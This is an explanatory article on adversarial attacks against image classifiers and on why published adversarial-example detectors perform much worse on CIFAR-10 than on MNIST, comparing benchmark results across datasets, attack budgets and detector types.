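# Why adversarial detectors work on MNIST but fail on CIFAR-10

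## Adversarial examples, detectors and the image datasets

An adversarial detector is a program that tries to tell whether someone has altered an image to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers have proposed dozens of detectors and usually test them on the same few public collections of small images. Many detectors flag most of the altered images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but far fewer on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs.

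### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image as three such grids, for red, green and blue. The values run from 0 to 255, though most papers divide by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An image classifier is a function that takes these numbers and returns a score for each class.

Nearly all the classifiers discussed here are convolutional neural networks. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) built a typical small one for MNIST to compare eight detectors in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. Its four convolutional layers slide 3×3-pixel filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. Two more layers of 256 units combine these responses, and a final layer produces ten numbers, one per digit.

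These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The classifier's prediction is the class with the highest score, and the literature calls that class's softmax value the confidence of the prediction. (It is a rescaled score, and nothing guarantees that an answer given with 84% confidence is right 84% of the time.)

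Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside its layers. For each labelled image, the training program computes a loss, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The program then uses calculus to find how the loss changes with each weight, and shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. An attacker can hold the weights fixed, use the same method to find how the loss changes with each pixel, and shift the pixels to raise the loss.

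### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

Take an image $x$ that the classifier $f$ labels correctly. An adversarial example is a second image $x'$, close to the first, that gets a different label:

$$\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

The difference $x' - x$ is the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The definition does not include human perception, but a small enough $\epsilon$ is meant to leave the picture looking the same to a person, so that the original label is still correct. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that a larger $\epsilon$ makes a wrong answer more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to notice.

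The double bars stand for a norm, which expresses the overall size of a list of pixel changes as a single number. The two norms that matter most here are L∞ and L2. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightnesses (0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4), and an attacker changes them to (0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3). Every pixel moves by 0.1, so the change has an L∞ size of 0.1 and an L2 size of $\sqrt{4 \times 0.1^2} = 0.2$. A second attacker changes only the third pixel, from 0.6 to 0.8. This change also has an L2 size of 0.2, but its L∞ size is twice as large, at 0.2. An L∞ budget therefore allows a small change to every pixel, while an L2 budget also allows a large change to a few pixels.

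The two norms also scale differently with image size, so attacks with the same budget in one norm can allow changes of different sizes in the other. Changing each of $n$ pixel values by $\epsilon$ gives an L2 change of $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. A greyscale MNIST image has 784 values and a colour CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so an L∞ budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255 (about 0.031) allows an L2 change of up to 0.88 on MNIST and 1.74 on CIFAR-10.

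Five attacks come up repeatedly in the detection literature. The differences that matter here are how small a change each attack makes to the image and how confident the classifier is in its wrong answer.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving each pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so its changes are large for what they achieve.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, trimming the result back inside the budget each time, and usually ends at a much more confident wrong answer.
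- Projected gradient descent (PGD) works like BIM but starts from a random point inside the budget, with similarly confident results.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and has a setting for how far the wrong class must lead.
- DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between classes and stops as soon as the label flips, which gives a very small change and a wrong answer that only just wins.

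FGSM is the oldest of the five and has the simplest formula: $x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$, where $\nabla_x \ell$ lists how the loss $\ell$ changes with each pixel. As *Feature Squeezing* (2017) points out, the same constant $\epsilon$ limits the change at every pixel, so L∞ is the natural norm for it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the method and tested it on a maxout network, which misclassified 89.4% of the altered images with an average confidence of 97.6%. A detector that flagged only low-confidence predictions would have missed many of these images.

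Repeating the FGSM step, as BIM does, makes the attack much stronger. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Aldahdooh and colleagues trained gets 89.1% of clean test images right. With an L∞ budget of 8 levels out of 255, FGSM reduced its accuracy to 14.5% and BIM reduced it to 1.9%.

### Detectors and how to score them

One defense against such attacks is to train a classifier that still labels adversarial inputs correctly. A detector only has to distinguish adversarial inputs from clean ones, so that the system can reject the adversarial ones or refer them to a person.

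Some detectors learn from examples of attacks. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) attached a small second network to an inner layer of a trained classifier. They made an adversarial copy of each training image, froze the classifier's weights, and trained the second network to output the probability that an input was adversarial. Other detectors use only clean images. Feature squeezing reduces the number of brightness levels in an image or smooths it slightly, runs the classifier on both the original and the simplified version, and compares the resulting class probabilities. The idea is that simplification barely changes the prediction for a clean image but often destroys a finely tuned perturbation.

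Most detectors compute a single score for each image and flag the image if the score crosses a chosen threshold. The detection rate is the share of successful adversarial examples that the detector flags. Aldahdooh and colleagues leave out attacked images that failed to fool the classifier when calculating this rate. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags.

Detection rate and false positive rate each mean little alone. In a set of 900 clean images and 100 successful adversarial examples, a detector that flags every image has a detection rate of 100%, but it is worthless because its false positive rate is also 100%. A second detector flags 90 of the adversarial images and 450 of the clean ones. Its detection rate of 90% looks excellent, but its false positive rate is 50%, and five out of every six alarms are false. A third detector flags 70 adversarial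 images and 18 clean ones. Its detection rate of 70% is the lowest of the three, but it is the only one worth using because its false positive rate is just 2%.

*VoteAlign* (2026) reports results for the GeoLID detector on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images. GeoLID flagged 84.16% of adversarial images and 56.95% of clean ones when its threshold was calibrated on the source dataset. When the threshold was calibrated on the target dataset, it flagged only 28.71% of adversarial images and 0.2% of clean ones.

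For this reason, researchers commonly fix the false positive rate before measuring detection. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses clean images to set each threshold for a target false positive rate of 2%. Even 2% can be too high when attacks are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 images were adversarial, a 2% rate on the other 990 would produce about 20 false alarms, twice the number of attacks.

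Aldahdooh and colleagues use looser false-alarm targets that vary between detectors, such as 5% for feature squeezing and 10% for several others. For one detector, MagNet, the target also varies between datasets, at 1% on MNIST and 5% elsewhere. This difference favours CIFAR-10, because a detector allowed more false alarms can flag more inputs, so it cannot by itself explain a lower detection rate there.

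A detection rate also depends on what the attacker knew. In an unaware attack, the attacker aims at the classifier alone and makes no allowance for a detector. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the detector and tries to get past it as well. Metzen and colleagues built an early example, which they called a dynamic adversary. Where BIM pushes up the classifier's loss, their attack pushes up a weighted mixture:

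$$(1-\sigma)\,J_{\text{cls}} + \sigma\,J_{\text{det}}$$

Here $J_{\text{cls}}$ is the classifier's loss on the correct label, and $J_{\text{det}}$ is the detector's loss on the label "adversarial". Raising $J_{\text{cls}}$ pushes the classifier toward a wrong label, and raising $J_{\text{det}}$ makes the detector less likely to flag the input. The attacker sets $\sigma$ between 0 and 1 to balance the two aims, and at $\sigma = 0$ the attack is an ordinary one that ignores the detector.

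An attacker can have every weight of the classifier (a "white-box" attack) and still not know that a detector exists. Aldahdooh and colleagues assumed throughout that the attacker did not know about the detector, so their detection rates are best read as upper limits on what the same detectors would achieve against a well-informed attacker.

### The four datasets

That comparison covers four datasets, and most other work on detection draws on the same ones.

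| Dataset | Content | Image size | Values per image | Classes | Classifier accuracy in Aldahdooh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28×28, greyscale | 784 | 10 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | Photographed house numbers | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographed animals and vehicles | 32×32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | 89.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Photographed objects of many kinds | 64×64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | 65% |

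MNIST dates from the early 1990s. Its 70,000 digits come from forms that US Census Bureau employees and American high-school students filled in by hand. Its makers shrank black-and-white scans of the digits to fit a 20×20-pixel box, which left some grey along the edges of the strokes, and then centred each digit in a 28×28 frame.

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton took them from the much larger 80 Million Tiny Images collection. The classes do not overlap. According to Krizhevsky's home page for the dataset, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, "automobile" includes SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. Within a class, the pose, background and lighting vary.

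Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet, the large photograph collection that drove much of the progress in image recognition. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet* lists 200 classes with 500 training images each, a tenth as many per class as CIFAR-10.

The networks in the table are fairly plain, and better ones exist. Metzen and colleagues attached their detector to a 32-layer network that scored 91.3% on CIFAR-10. *CoSwin* (2025), a recent design for small images, reaches 96.63% on CIFAR-10 and 98.07% on SVHN, and the best published result on CIFAR-10 had reached 99.5% by 2021. CIFAR-10 is therefore no longer hard to classify, so classification errors alone can't explain why detection is harder there.

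SVHN, short for Street View House Numbers, is the most useful of the four datasets for telling the possible explanations apart. In *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Netzer, Wang and colleagues cropped its digits from Google Street View photographs and had paid workers transcribe them. They released 73,257 digits for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 easier ones as extra training data. The originals range from 9 to 403 pixels high and are all resized to 32×32. Blur, distortion, uneven light and a wide range of fonts make them much harder to read than MNIST's characters, which the team called "clean, isolated, quasi-binary". The team put human accuracy at 98.0% and attributed the mistakes mainly to low resolution, blur and confusion between digit and background.

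SVHN has the same ten digit classes as MNIST, but its images are photographs, like those in CIFAR-10. *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection* (2025) places it between the two in complexity, with MNIST among the simple datasets and CIFAR-10 among the highly diverse ones. Detectors should do well on SVHN if they work on MNIST because ten digit shapes are an easy set of classes, but they should have the same trouble on SVHN as on CIFAR-10 if photographs themselves are the cause.

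Aldahdooh and colleagues used nearly the same network for MNIST and SVHN, changing only the sizes of the two layers before the output. This makes the two datasets easier to compare, but the comparison is still not a controlled experiment. SVHN adds colour, camera noise, cluttered backgrounds and about four times as many values per image, and any of these could cause a drop in detection from MNIST to SVHN.

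## How large the gap is and how it has been explained

The best-known measurement of the gap comes from Aldahdooh and colleagues, who ran eight published detectors on all four datasets. Every attack was unaware of the detector, and all the detectors protected the same classifier on each dataset. Most of the attacks were white-box, with 17 to 19 combinations of attack and budget per dataset. They also ran four black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query the classifier but cannot see its weights, and a set of grey-box attacks, in which the attacker builds a substitute classifier and hopes that inputs that fool it will also fool the original.

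### The eight detectors and their thresholds

Three of the detectors learn from examples of attacks.

- KD+BU (kernel density and Bayesian uncertainty) measures how close an image lies to training images of the predicted class, as represented in the classifier's inner layers. It also measures how much the prediction varies when parts of the network switch off at random, a technique called dropout.
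- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) uses the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours, again inside the network, to estimate how many directions the data spread out in around it. Adversarial examples tend to have higher values.
- NSS (natural scene statistics) ignores the classifier. It summarises the local contrast of an image in 18 numbers and checks whether they look more like those of clean images or of PGD attacks.

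The other five learn from clean images only.

- Feature squeezing, the simplify-and-compare method described earlier, reduced every pixel to pure black or white on MNIST but kept 32 levels per channel on the colour datasets.
- MagNet passes the image through small networks that have learned to reproduce clean images, and measures how badly they reproduce it.
- DNR (deep neural rejection) trains extra classifiers on the outputs of several layers, combines them, and flags an image if even its best class gets a low score.
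- SFAD (selective and feature-based adversarial detection) also trains classifiers on several layers. It flags an image if they are unsure or if they disagree with the original classifier.
- NIC (neural-network invariant checking) learns which outputs clean images produce at each layer and how one layer's outputs lead to the next, and flags images that depart from the pattern.

LID has the least obvious definition of these. If $r_1$ to $r_k$ are the distances from an image to its $k$ nearest neighbours, in increasing order, the estimate is

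$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give a value of about 1.7, while four at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give about 12.5. The second value is higher because points that spread out in many directions tend to be nearly the same distance from one another.

The earlier false positive targets apply only to the detectors that learn from clean images, and NIC has a setting that gives a rate of about 10%. KD+BU, LID and NSS have no target. A small trained classifier sets their decision boundaries, so their false positive rates vary between datasets and, for KD+BU and LID, between attacks. KD+BU and LID were retrained for each attack on 70% of the test images and tested on the other 30%, so every white-box attack they were tested on was one they had been trained to detect. NSS was trained only on PGD and then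 tested on the other attacks.

### Average results

The table gives average detection rates against white-box attacks, with average false positive rates in brackets. All figures are percentages.

| Detector | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 53.0 (2.3) | 48.7 (8.6) | 46.3 (3.9) | 30.6 (1.9) |
| LID | 76.1 (1.2) | 58.5 (10.8) | 67.1 (10.0) | 45.9 (8.1) |
| NSS | 77.2 (0.0) | 54.2 (0.5) | 47.9 (6.6) | 44.8 (21.9) |
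| Feature squeezing | 94.6 (5.3) | 35.1 (5.1) | 43.9 (5.1) | 28.6 (5.3) |
| MagNet | 78.7 (0.2) | 40.4 (0.5) | 10.1 (0.8) | 1.2 (0.9) |
| DNR | 67.2 (10.0) | 34.5 (10.0) | 27.2 (10.0) | not tested |
| SFAD | 90.0 (10.8) | 49.8 (11.0) | 51.7 (10.9) | 35.5 (16.4) |
| NIC | 99.8 (10.1) | 85.7 (10.0) | 78.7 (10.1) | 100 (10.1) |
| Mean detection rate | 79.6 | 50.9 | 46.6 | 40.9 |

Every detector did worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, by 33 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 7 points for KD+BU to 69 for MagNet. The perturbation limit was also higher on MNIST, which may account for part of the gap.

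Most of the drop comes from the five detectors that learn from clean images only. Their mean detection rate fell from 86% on MNIST to 42% on CIFAR-10, while the mean for the three that learn from attacks fell from 69% to 54%. The second comparison slightly understates the drop, because all three of those detectors raised more false alarms on CIFAR-10. LID's false positive rate rose from 1.2% to 10.0%, and its detection rate would presumably have fallen further if the false positive rate had stayed the same.

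MagNet's result on CIFAR-10, by contrast, understates how many attacks it can detect. Its false positive rate was 0.8% against a target of 5%, so the threshold was much stricter than intended, and a looser one would have caught more attacks. The team also tested MagNet without its second stage, which tries to repair the image. Excluding MagNet, the gap is still large, with means of 80% on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10.

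SVHN also consists of digits, but its mean is only 4 points above that of CIFAR-10, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that detectors do well on MNIST because digits are easy. The results for black-box attacks are less clear, with means of 77% on MNIST, 67% on SVHN and 52% on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, some detectors do worse than chance against some attacks, flagging a smaller share of attacked images than of clean ones. Feature squeezing flagged 5.1% of clean images but only 0.2% of PGD examples with an L∞ budget of 16 levels out of 255. On MNIST, it caught 95% of PGD examples even with a budget of 64. DNR flagged 10% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 4.3% of BIM examples with a budget of 8. This is probably because PGD and BIM make the classifier give wrong answers with high confidence. A confident answer tends to survive squeezing and also gets a high score from DNR, so the attacked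 images look more normal than the clean ones by both measures.

Lighter attacks reverse the ranking. Feature squeezing caught 74% of PGD examples on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.25, but 45% at 0.5. LID's detection rate rose from 31% to 78% over the same range, with a false positive rate of about 17% in both cases. An average over 18 attacks therefore depends heavily on which attacks are included. The choice of attacks could explain a difference of a few points between two detectors or two datasets, but it is less likely to explain a difference of 33 points.

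### Where the gap closes or reverses

LID detected more black-box adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, 89% compared with 67%. Some of that advantage comes from a higher false positive rate, 7.1% compared with 1.4%. LID also did better on CIFAR-10 against white-box PGD attacks, where its false positive rate was below 0.5% on both datasets. It detected 99.2% of examples on CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 16, and 75.0% on MNIST with a budget of 64. Both attacks left the classifier with less than 1% accuracy.

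This advantage did not hold when the same PGD attacks came from a substitute classifier. LID then caught 0.8% of the examples on CIFAR-10 and 53% on MNIST, and KD+BU fell from 99.9% to 0.3% on CIFAR-10. The seven detectors tested against grey-box attacks (all but NIC) had a mean detection rate of 78% on MNIST and 37% on CIFAR-10, a wider gap than with white-box attacks.

NIC is a different kind of exception. On Tiny-ImageNet it flagged every successful adversarial example from all 21 white-box and black-box attack settings, at a false positive rate of 10%. This is surprising because it caught only 44% of FGSM examples with a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. The Tiny-ImageNet classifier, DenseNet-201, was also much deeper, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the network from that of the images. Still, if the result is right, a detector can work on detailed photographs in 200 classes.

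An older test found a gap in the opposite direction. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors, using their own attack to find small perturbations on each dataset. When the attack did not account for the detector, the dropout measurement that later formed half of KD+BU caught 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner give no false positive rates with these figures, so the higher detection rate may have come with more false alarms.

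Kernel density, the other half of KD+BU, detected the attack on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10. The method relies on adversarial examples lying in less dense regions than the original images, but on CIFAR-10 they lay in denser regions in 80% of cases. KD+BU may have the smallest drop in the later comparison because its two halves behave so differently.

Most of the other results in Carlini and Wagner also show detectors working better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. They tested two detectors trained directly on adversarial images, and both caught at least 98% of examples on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a detection rate of 70% came with a false positive rate of 40%. However, a detector based on statistics of the network's inner layers failed on both datasets. Its first stage caught 62% of examples on MNIST at a false positive rate of 37%, and 56% on CIFAR-10 at 40%.

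### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

The gap persists in more recent work, although its size depends on how one matches the attacks. Rojas's (2025) master's thesis, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection*, compared one new detector with three older ones. Every dataset had the same attack budgets and the same type of classifier, a standard 18-layer network called ResNet-18.

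The new detector uses ten small "student" networks trained to imitate the features of a larger "teacher" network on clean images, and it flags images on which their features differ too much from the teacher's. The three older detectors are LID, Mahalanobis and ACGAN. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the average of the nearest class, allowing for how widely the features normally vary. ACGAN uses a network trained to tell real images from generated ones, and checks both whether an image looks real and whether the predicted label suits it.

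Rojas scores each detector by the area under its curve of detection rate against false positive rate, up to a false positive rate of 20%. Dividing by the maximum possible area, 0.2, gives the average detection rate over that range. Random guessing would average 10%. The table shows these averages for PGD attacks, with the L∞ budget in brightness levels out of 255.

| Budget | Dataset | Classifier accuracy under attack | ACGAN | LID | Mahalanobis | Student–teacher |
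|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | MNIST | 99.5% | 7% | 24% | 93% | 100% |
| 4 | CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 77% | 27% | 48% | 23% |
| 8 | MNIST | 99.1% | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | CIFAR-10 | 0.4% | 78% | 35% | 84% | 44% |
| 32 | MNIST | 21.6% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 32 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 60% | 77% | 100% | 99% |
| 64 | MNIST | 3.1% | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 64 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0% | 55% | 90% | 100% | 100% |

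At a budget of 8, the student–teacher detector appears to show the familiar gap, scoring 100% on MNIST and 44% on CIFAR-10, but these scores count every perturbed image, including those that failed to fool the classifier. On MNIST the classifier still got 99.1% of the images right at that budget, so most of the perturbations detected were harmless. This also explains ACGAN's score of 6%, since its detection depends partly on whether the label suits the image, and nearly all the labels were still correct.

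At a budget of 32 or more, the gap nearly disappears for the Mahalanobis and student–teacher detectors. However, an attacker on CIFAR-10 does not need a budget that large, because a budget of 4 already cuts the classifier's accuracy to 5.0%. Similar damage on MNIST takes a budget of 64. Between these two attacks, LID falls from 100% on MNIST to 27% on CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis detector from 100% to 48%, and the student–teacher detector from 100% to 23%. Only ACGAN performs similarly on both datasets, at 82% and 77%.

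Results on SVHN depend on the detector. At a budget of 8, the student–teacher detector scores 92%, close to its MNIST result, while LID scores 34%, about the same as on CIFAR-10. Only one of the four detectors was new in 2025, so the thesis is better evidence that the gap persists with a newer classifier and matched budgets than that it affects recent detectors in general.

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) shows no gap on a related problem, recovering the correct label of an image after a detector has flagged it. The method attacks the image again until its label changes, then takes the new label as the correct one. It recovered the correct label for at least 99.7% of untargeted BIM examples on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for more than 90% of examples from each of the six other attacks. All the inputs are adversarial by design,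 so these rates do not measure false alarms. The results suggest that adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 have a weakness that defenders can use, even where many detectors miss them.

### The three suggested explanations

Aldahdooh and colleagues discuss the reasons for the gap in one short passage near the end of their review. They observe that MNIST was easy for most detectors and the other datasets were hard, and write that this "might be due to" three things, none of which they tested experimentally.

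The first explanation is that the "dataset has noisy samples". The team does not say whether this means pixel noise (random variation in pixel values from sensors, compression or resizing) or label noise (wrong labels). Pixel noise seems the more natural reading, because elsewhere in the review they blame "noise images" for the high false positive rate of NSS on Tiny-ImageNet, and NSS uses only pixel values.

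If pixel noise is the cause, adding it to MNIST should make detectors fail there, and removing it from CIFAR-10 should improve detection. Detectors should also perform poorly on SVHN, which contains blurred street photographs, and they do. If label noise is the cause, correcting the wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and retraining should raise detection rates even if the images stay the same, and adding wrong labels to MNIST should lower detection rates there.

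The second suggestion is that the networks are "either very complex or very over-parametrized", meaning they have more adjustable weights than they need to fit their training data. If so, detection should get worse as the classifier grows while the dataset stays the same, and it should fail even on MNIST if the network is sufficiently oversized.

The results above fit poorly with this explanation. Mean detection fell from 80% on MNIST to 51% on SVHN although the two classifiers were nearly identical. SVHN is harder to fit, so if anything its network had less spare capacity. Rojas used a ResNet-18 throughout, which is far larger than MNIST requires, yet three of the four detectors were close to perfect on MNIST against successful attacks. Neither comparison is a clean test, because the images changed along with the amount of spare capacity. It is also odd that the team offers this explanation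 for its own CIFAR-10 results, since it chose a modest network for that dataset to avoid such problems.

The third suggestion concerns "the behaviors of the CNN [convolutional neural network] with respect to the content itself". The team's example is an attack that barely changes which regions of the image matter most to the prediction, so the detector has little to detect. If this is right, attacks should move the important regions less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and within CIFAR-10 the detectors should mostly miss the images whose important regions moved least. But the team also remarks that small perturbations strongly affect these regions on CIFAR-10, which suggests the opposite.

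The second and third suggestions also do not easily explain the results for NSS and MagNet. As tested, these detectors use only the pixels, not the classifier, yet their detection rates fell by 29 and 69 points between MNIST and CIFAR-10. The classifier's size, or the regions it relies on, could affect them only indirectly, by changing the perturbations that the attacks produce. When Aldahdooh and colleagues discuss MagNet separately, they give a fourth reason, that the perturbations on CIFAR-10 were too small to make the reconstruction noticeably worse.

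## Perturbation size and distance to the decision boundary

Perturbation size could matter for many detectors besides MagNet. Attacks usually change MNIST images more than CIFAR-10 images, and larger changes may be easier to detect. Unless the perturbations are the same size on both datasets, a lower detection rate on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence for any explanation based on noise or network size.

In their comparison, Aldahdooh and colleagues used L∞ budgets of 32 to 128 brightness levels out of 255 on MNIST, but only 8 to 32 on CIFAR-10. Their L2 budgets for PGD were 1 to 2 on MNIST and 0.25 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Smaller budgets also confound the drop in detection from MNIST to SVHN, where the L∞ budgets were 8 and 16.

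Attacks with small perturbations mostly fail on MNIST, which is a good reason to use larger ones. FGSM with a budget of 32 levels left the MNIST classifier with 77.0% accuracy. The same budget left the CIFAR-10 classifier with 11.3%, only slightly less than at 8 levels.

### The same budget on both datasets

FGSM at 32 levels is the only L∞ setting that the team ran on both datasets. The table shows detection rates at that budget for both datasets and at the two smaller budgets for CIFAR-10, with false positive rates in brackets. All figures are percentages.

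| Detector | MNIST, 32 | CIFAR-10, 32 | CIFAR-10, 16 | CIFAR-10, 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 85.5 (3.5) | 0.1 (0.0) | 33.2 | 35.0 |
| LID | 81.7 (1.4) | 94.2 (0.1) | 81.2 | 53.0 |
| NSS | 100 (0.0) | 99.7 (6.6) | 99.9 | 87.6 |
| Feature squeezing | 97.8 (5.3) | 32.8 (5.1) | 35.3 | 29.3 |
| MagNet | 100 (0.2) | 100 (0.8) | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| DNR | 59.3 (10.0) | 27.2 (10.0) | 31.4 | 32.1 |
| SFAD | 97.8 (10.8) | 92.6 (10.9) | 79.9 | 67.9 |
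| NIC | 100 (10.1) | 87.3 (10.1) | 58.5 | 43.6 |
| Mean | 90.3 | 66.7 | 52.8 | 43.7 |

The CIFAR-10 mean is 47 points below the MNIST mean of 90.3% at a budget of 8 and 24 points below it at a budget of 32, so matching the budget removes about half the gap for this attack. KD+BU accounts for much of the rest. Without it, the means are 91% for MNIST and 76% for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 32. KD+BU's trained decision rule classified almost every CIFAR-10 image as clean, attacked or not, which looks more like a failure to train the detector than proof that the attack left no trace.

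The gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 disappears for MagNet and NSS, although NSS raises more false alarms on CIFAR-10. LID does better on CIFAR-10. Feature squeezing and DNR still do much worse on CIFAR-10, and a larger perturbation budget barely changes their results there, so perturbation size can't explain their poor performance. Both rely on the classifier's response to the image rather than on the pixels alone. Feature squeezing also has an advantage on MNIST, where it reduces every pixel to black or white.

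MagNet is the detector most sensitive to the budget. On CIFAR-10, its detection rate rises from 0.7% at a budget of 8 to 3.1% at 16 and 100% at 32. MagNet flags images that its small networks reproduce badly, but a slight perturbation increases the reproduction error by less than that error normally varies between clean photographs. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, so the error probably rises by a similar amount for every image, which would push almost all of them past the detection threshold at about the same budget.

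MagNet also fails on MNIST if the perturbation is small enough. Against PGD with L2 budgets of 1, 1.5 and 2, it caught 11%, 61% and 93% of successful examples. But even for MagNet, budget alone doesn't explain the detection rate. At a budget of 16 levels, it flagged 88% of BIM examples on SVHN and 0.7% on CIFAR-10, though the images are the same size. Cropped house numbers may be easier to reproduce than animals and vehicles, which would make the same perturbation stand out more.

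Attacks with the same L∞ budget can differ in L2 size. Changing every value by 32 levels produces an L2 size of 3.5 on MNIST and 7.0 on CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-10 images have more values. In the FGSM comparison, detectors therefore have a larger total change to find on CIFAR-10.

The L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the values, shifts the comparison the other way. An L1 budget of 15, spread evenly, allows about 5 levels per value on MNIST and just over 1 on CIFAR-10. Aldahdooh and colleagues ran PGD with L1 budgets of 10 and 15 on both datasets, and all eight detectors did worse on CIFAR-10 at both budgets. At a budget of 10, the mean detection rate was 71% on MNIST and 34% on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 15, it was 76% on MNIST and 37% on CIFAR-10. These gaps are slightly larger than the overall gap of 33 points.

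The two datasets can also be compared at equal classifier accuracy under attack instead of equal perturbation size. DeepFool, which chooses the size of its own perturbation, left both classifiers with about 5% accuracy. The mean detection rate was 87% on MNIST and 59% on CIFAR-10. However, MagNet detected 57% of the DeepFool examples on CIFAR-10, although it had missed nearly all FGSM examples at 8 levels. Many of the DeepFool perturbations may therefore have been larger than expected from an attack designed to find small ones.

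The gap shrinks to 24 points, stays near 30 or grows to almost 40, depending on how one matches the attacks. Perturbation size explains most of the failure for some pixel-based detectors but little of it for feature squeezing or DNR.

### Why small changes are enough on CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner measured how far their attack had to move an image before an unprotected classifier gave the wrong answer. With pixel values scaled to a range of 1, the mean L2 distance was 2.05 on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10, a 12-fold difference. If the changes were spread evenly over all pixel values, each would change by about 19 brightness levels on MNIST and 0.8 on CIFAR-10.

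These attacks were targeted, meaning that each aimed at a particular wrong class, so the nearest misclassified input would usually be closer. The networks also differed, with a standard convolutional network on MNIST and a much deeper residual network on CIFAR-10, so the distances depend on the classifier as well as the dataset.

Two things determine how far an image is from the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes. One is the lead of the correct class over its rival. The other is how quickly that lead shrinks as the image changes. If the lead is $m$ and shrinks at a steady rate of $s$ per unit of L2 distance in the steepest direction, the boundary is at distance

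$$d = \frac{m}{s}$$

If the top class's score leads the runner-up's by 6 and that lead shrinks by 3 per unit of perturbation, the decision boundary is 2 units away. If it shrinks by 30 per unit, the boundary is 0.2 units away. Real networks are not linear, but DeepFool uses this linear approximation at each step and then recalculates it.

A simpler possibility is that the classes in CIFAR-10 are too close together for any classifier to leave much room between them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) tested this by measuring the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest L∞ distances, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

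| Dataset | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |

The SVHN training figure leaves out three images: two duplicates with conflicting labels and one very noisy example. In every case the distance between two images of different classes is more than twice the usual perturbation budget, so an attacker can't reach the midpoint between them.

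Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier always exists for classes separated in this way. Their classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A CIFAR-10 training image changed by at most 0.031 is still within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every other class, so its label stays the same. The same method works for any perturbation budget up to half the distance between the classes.

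*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) shows that a neural network can also represent such a classifier, using a two-layer construction that compares an input with every stored training image. On MNIST, half the class distance is 0.369, which exceeds the larger budget of 0.3 that the paper lists. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.106, and the budget is the same as in the table. The FGSM budget of 32/255, or 0.125, exceeds half the class distance on CIFAR-10 but is far below it on MNIST. However, the class distance depends on the closest pair of images, and most pairs are further apart.

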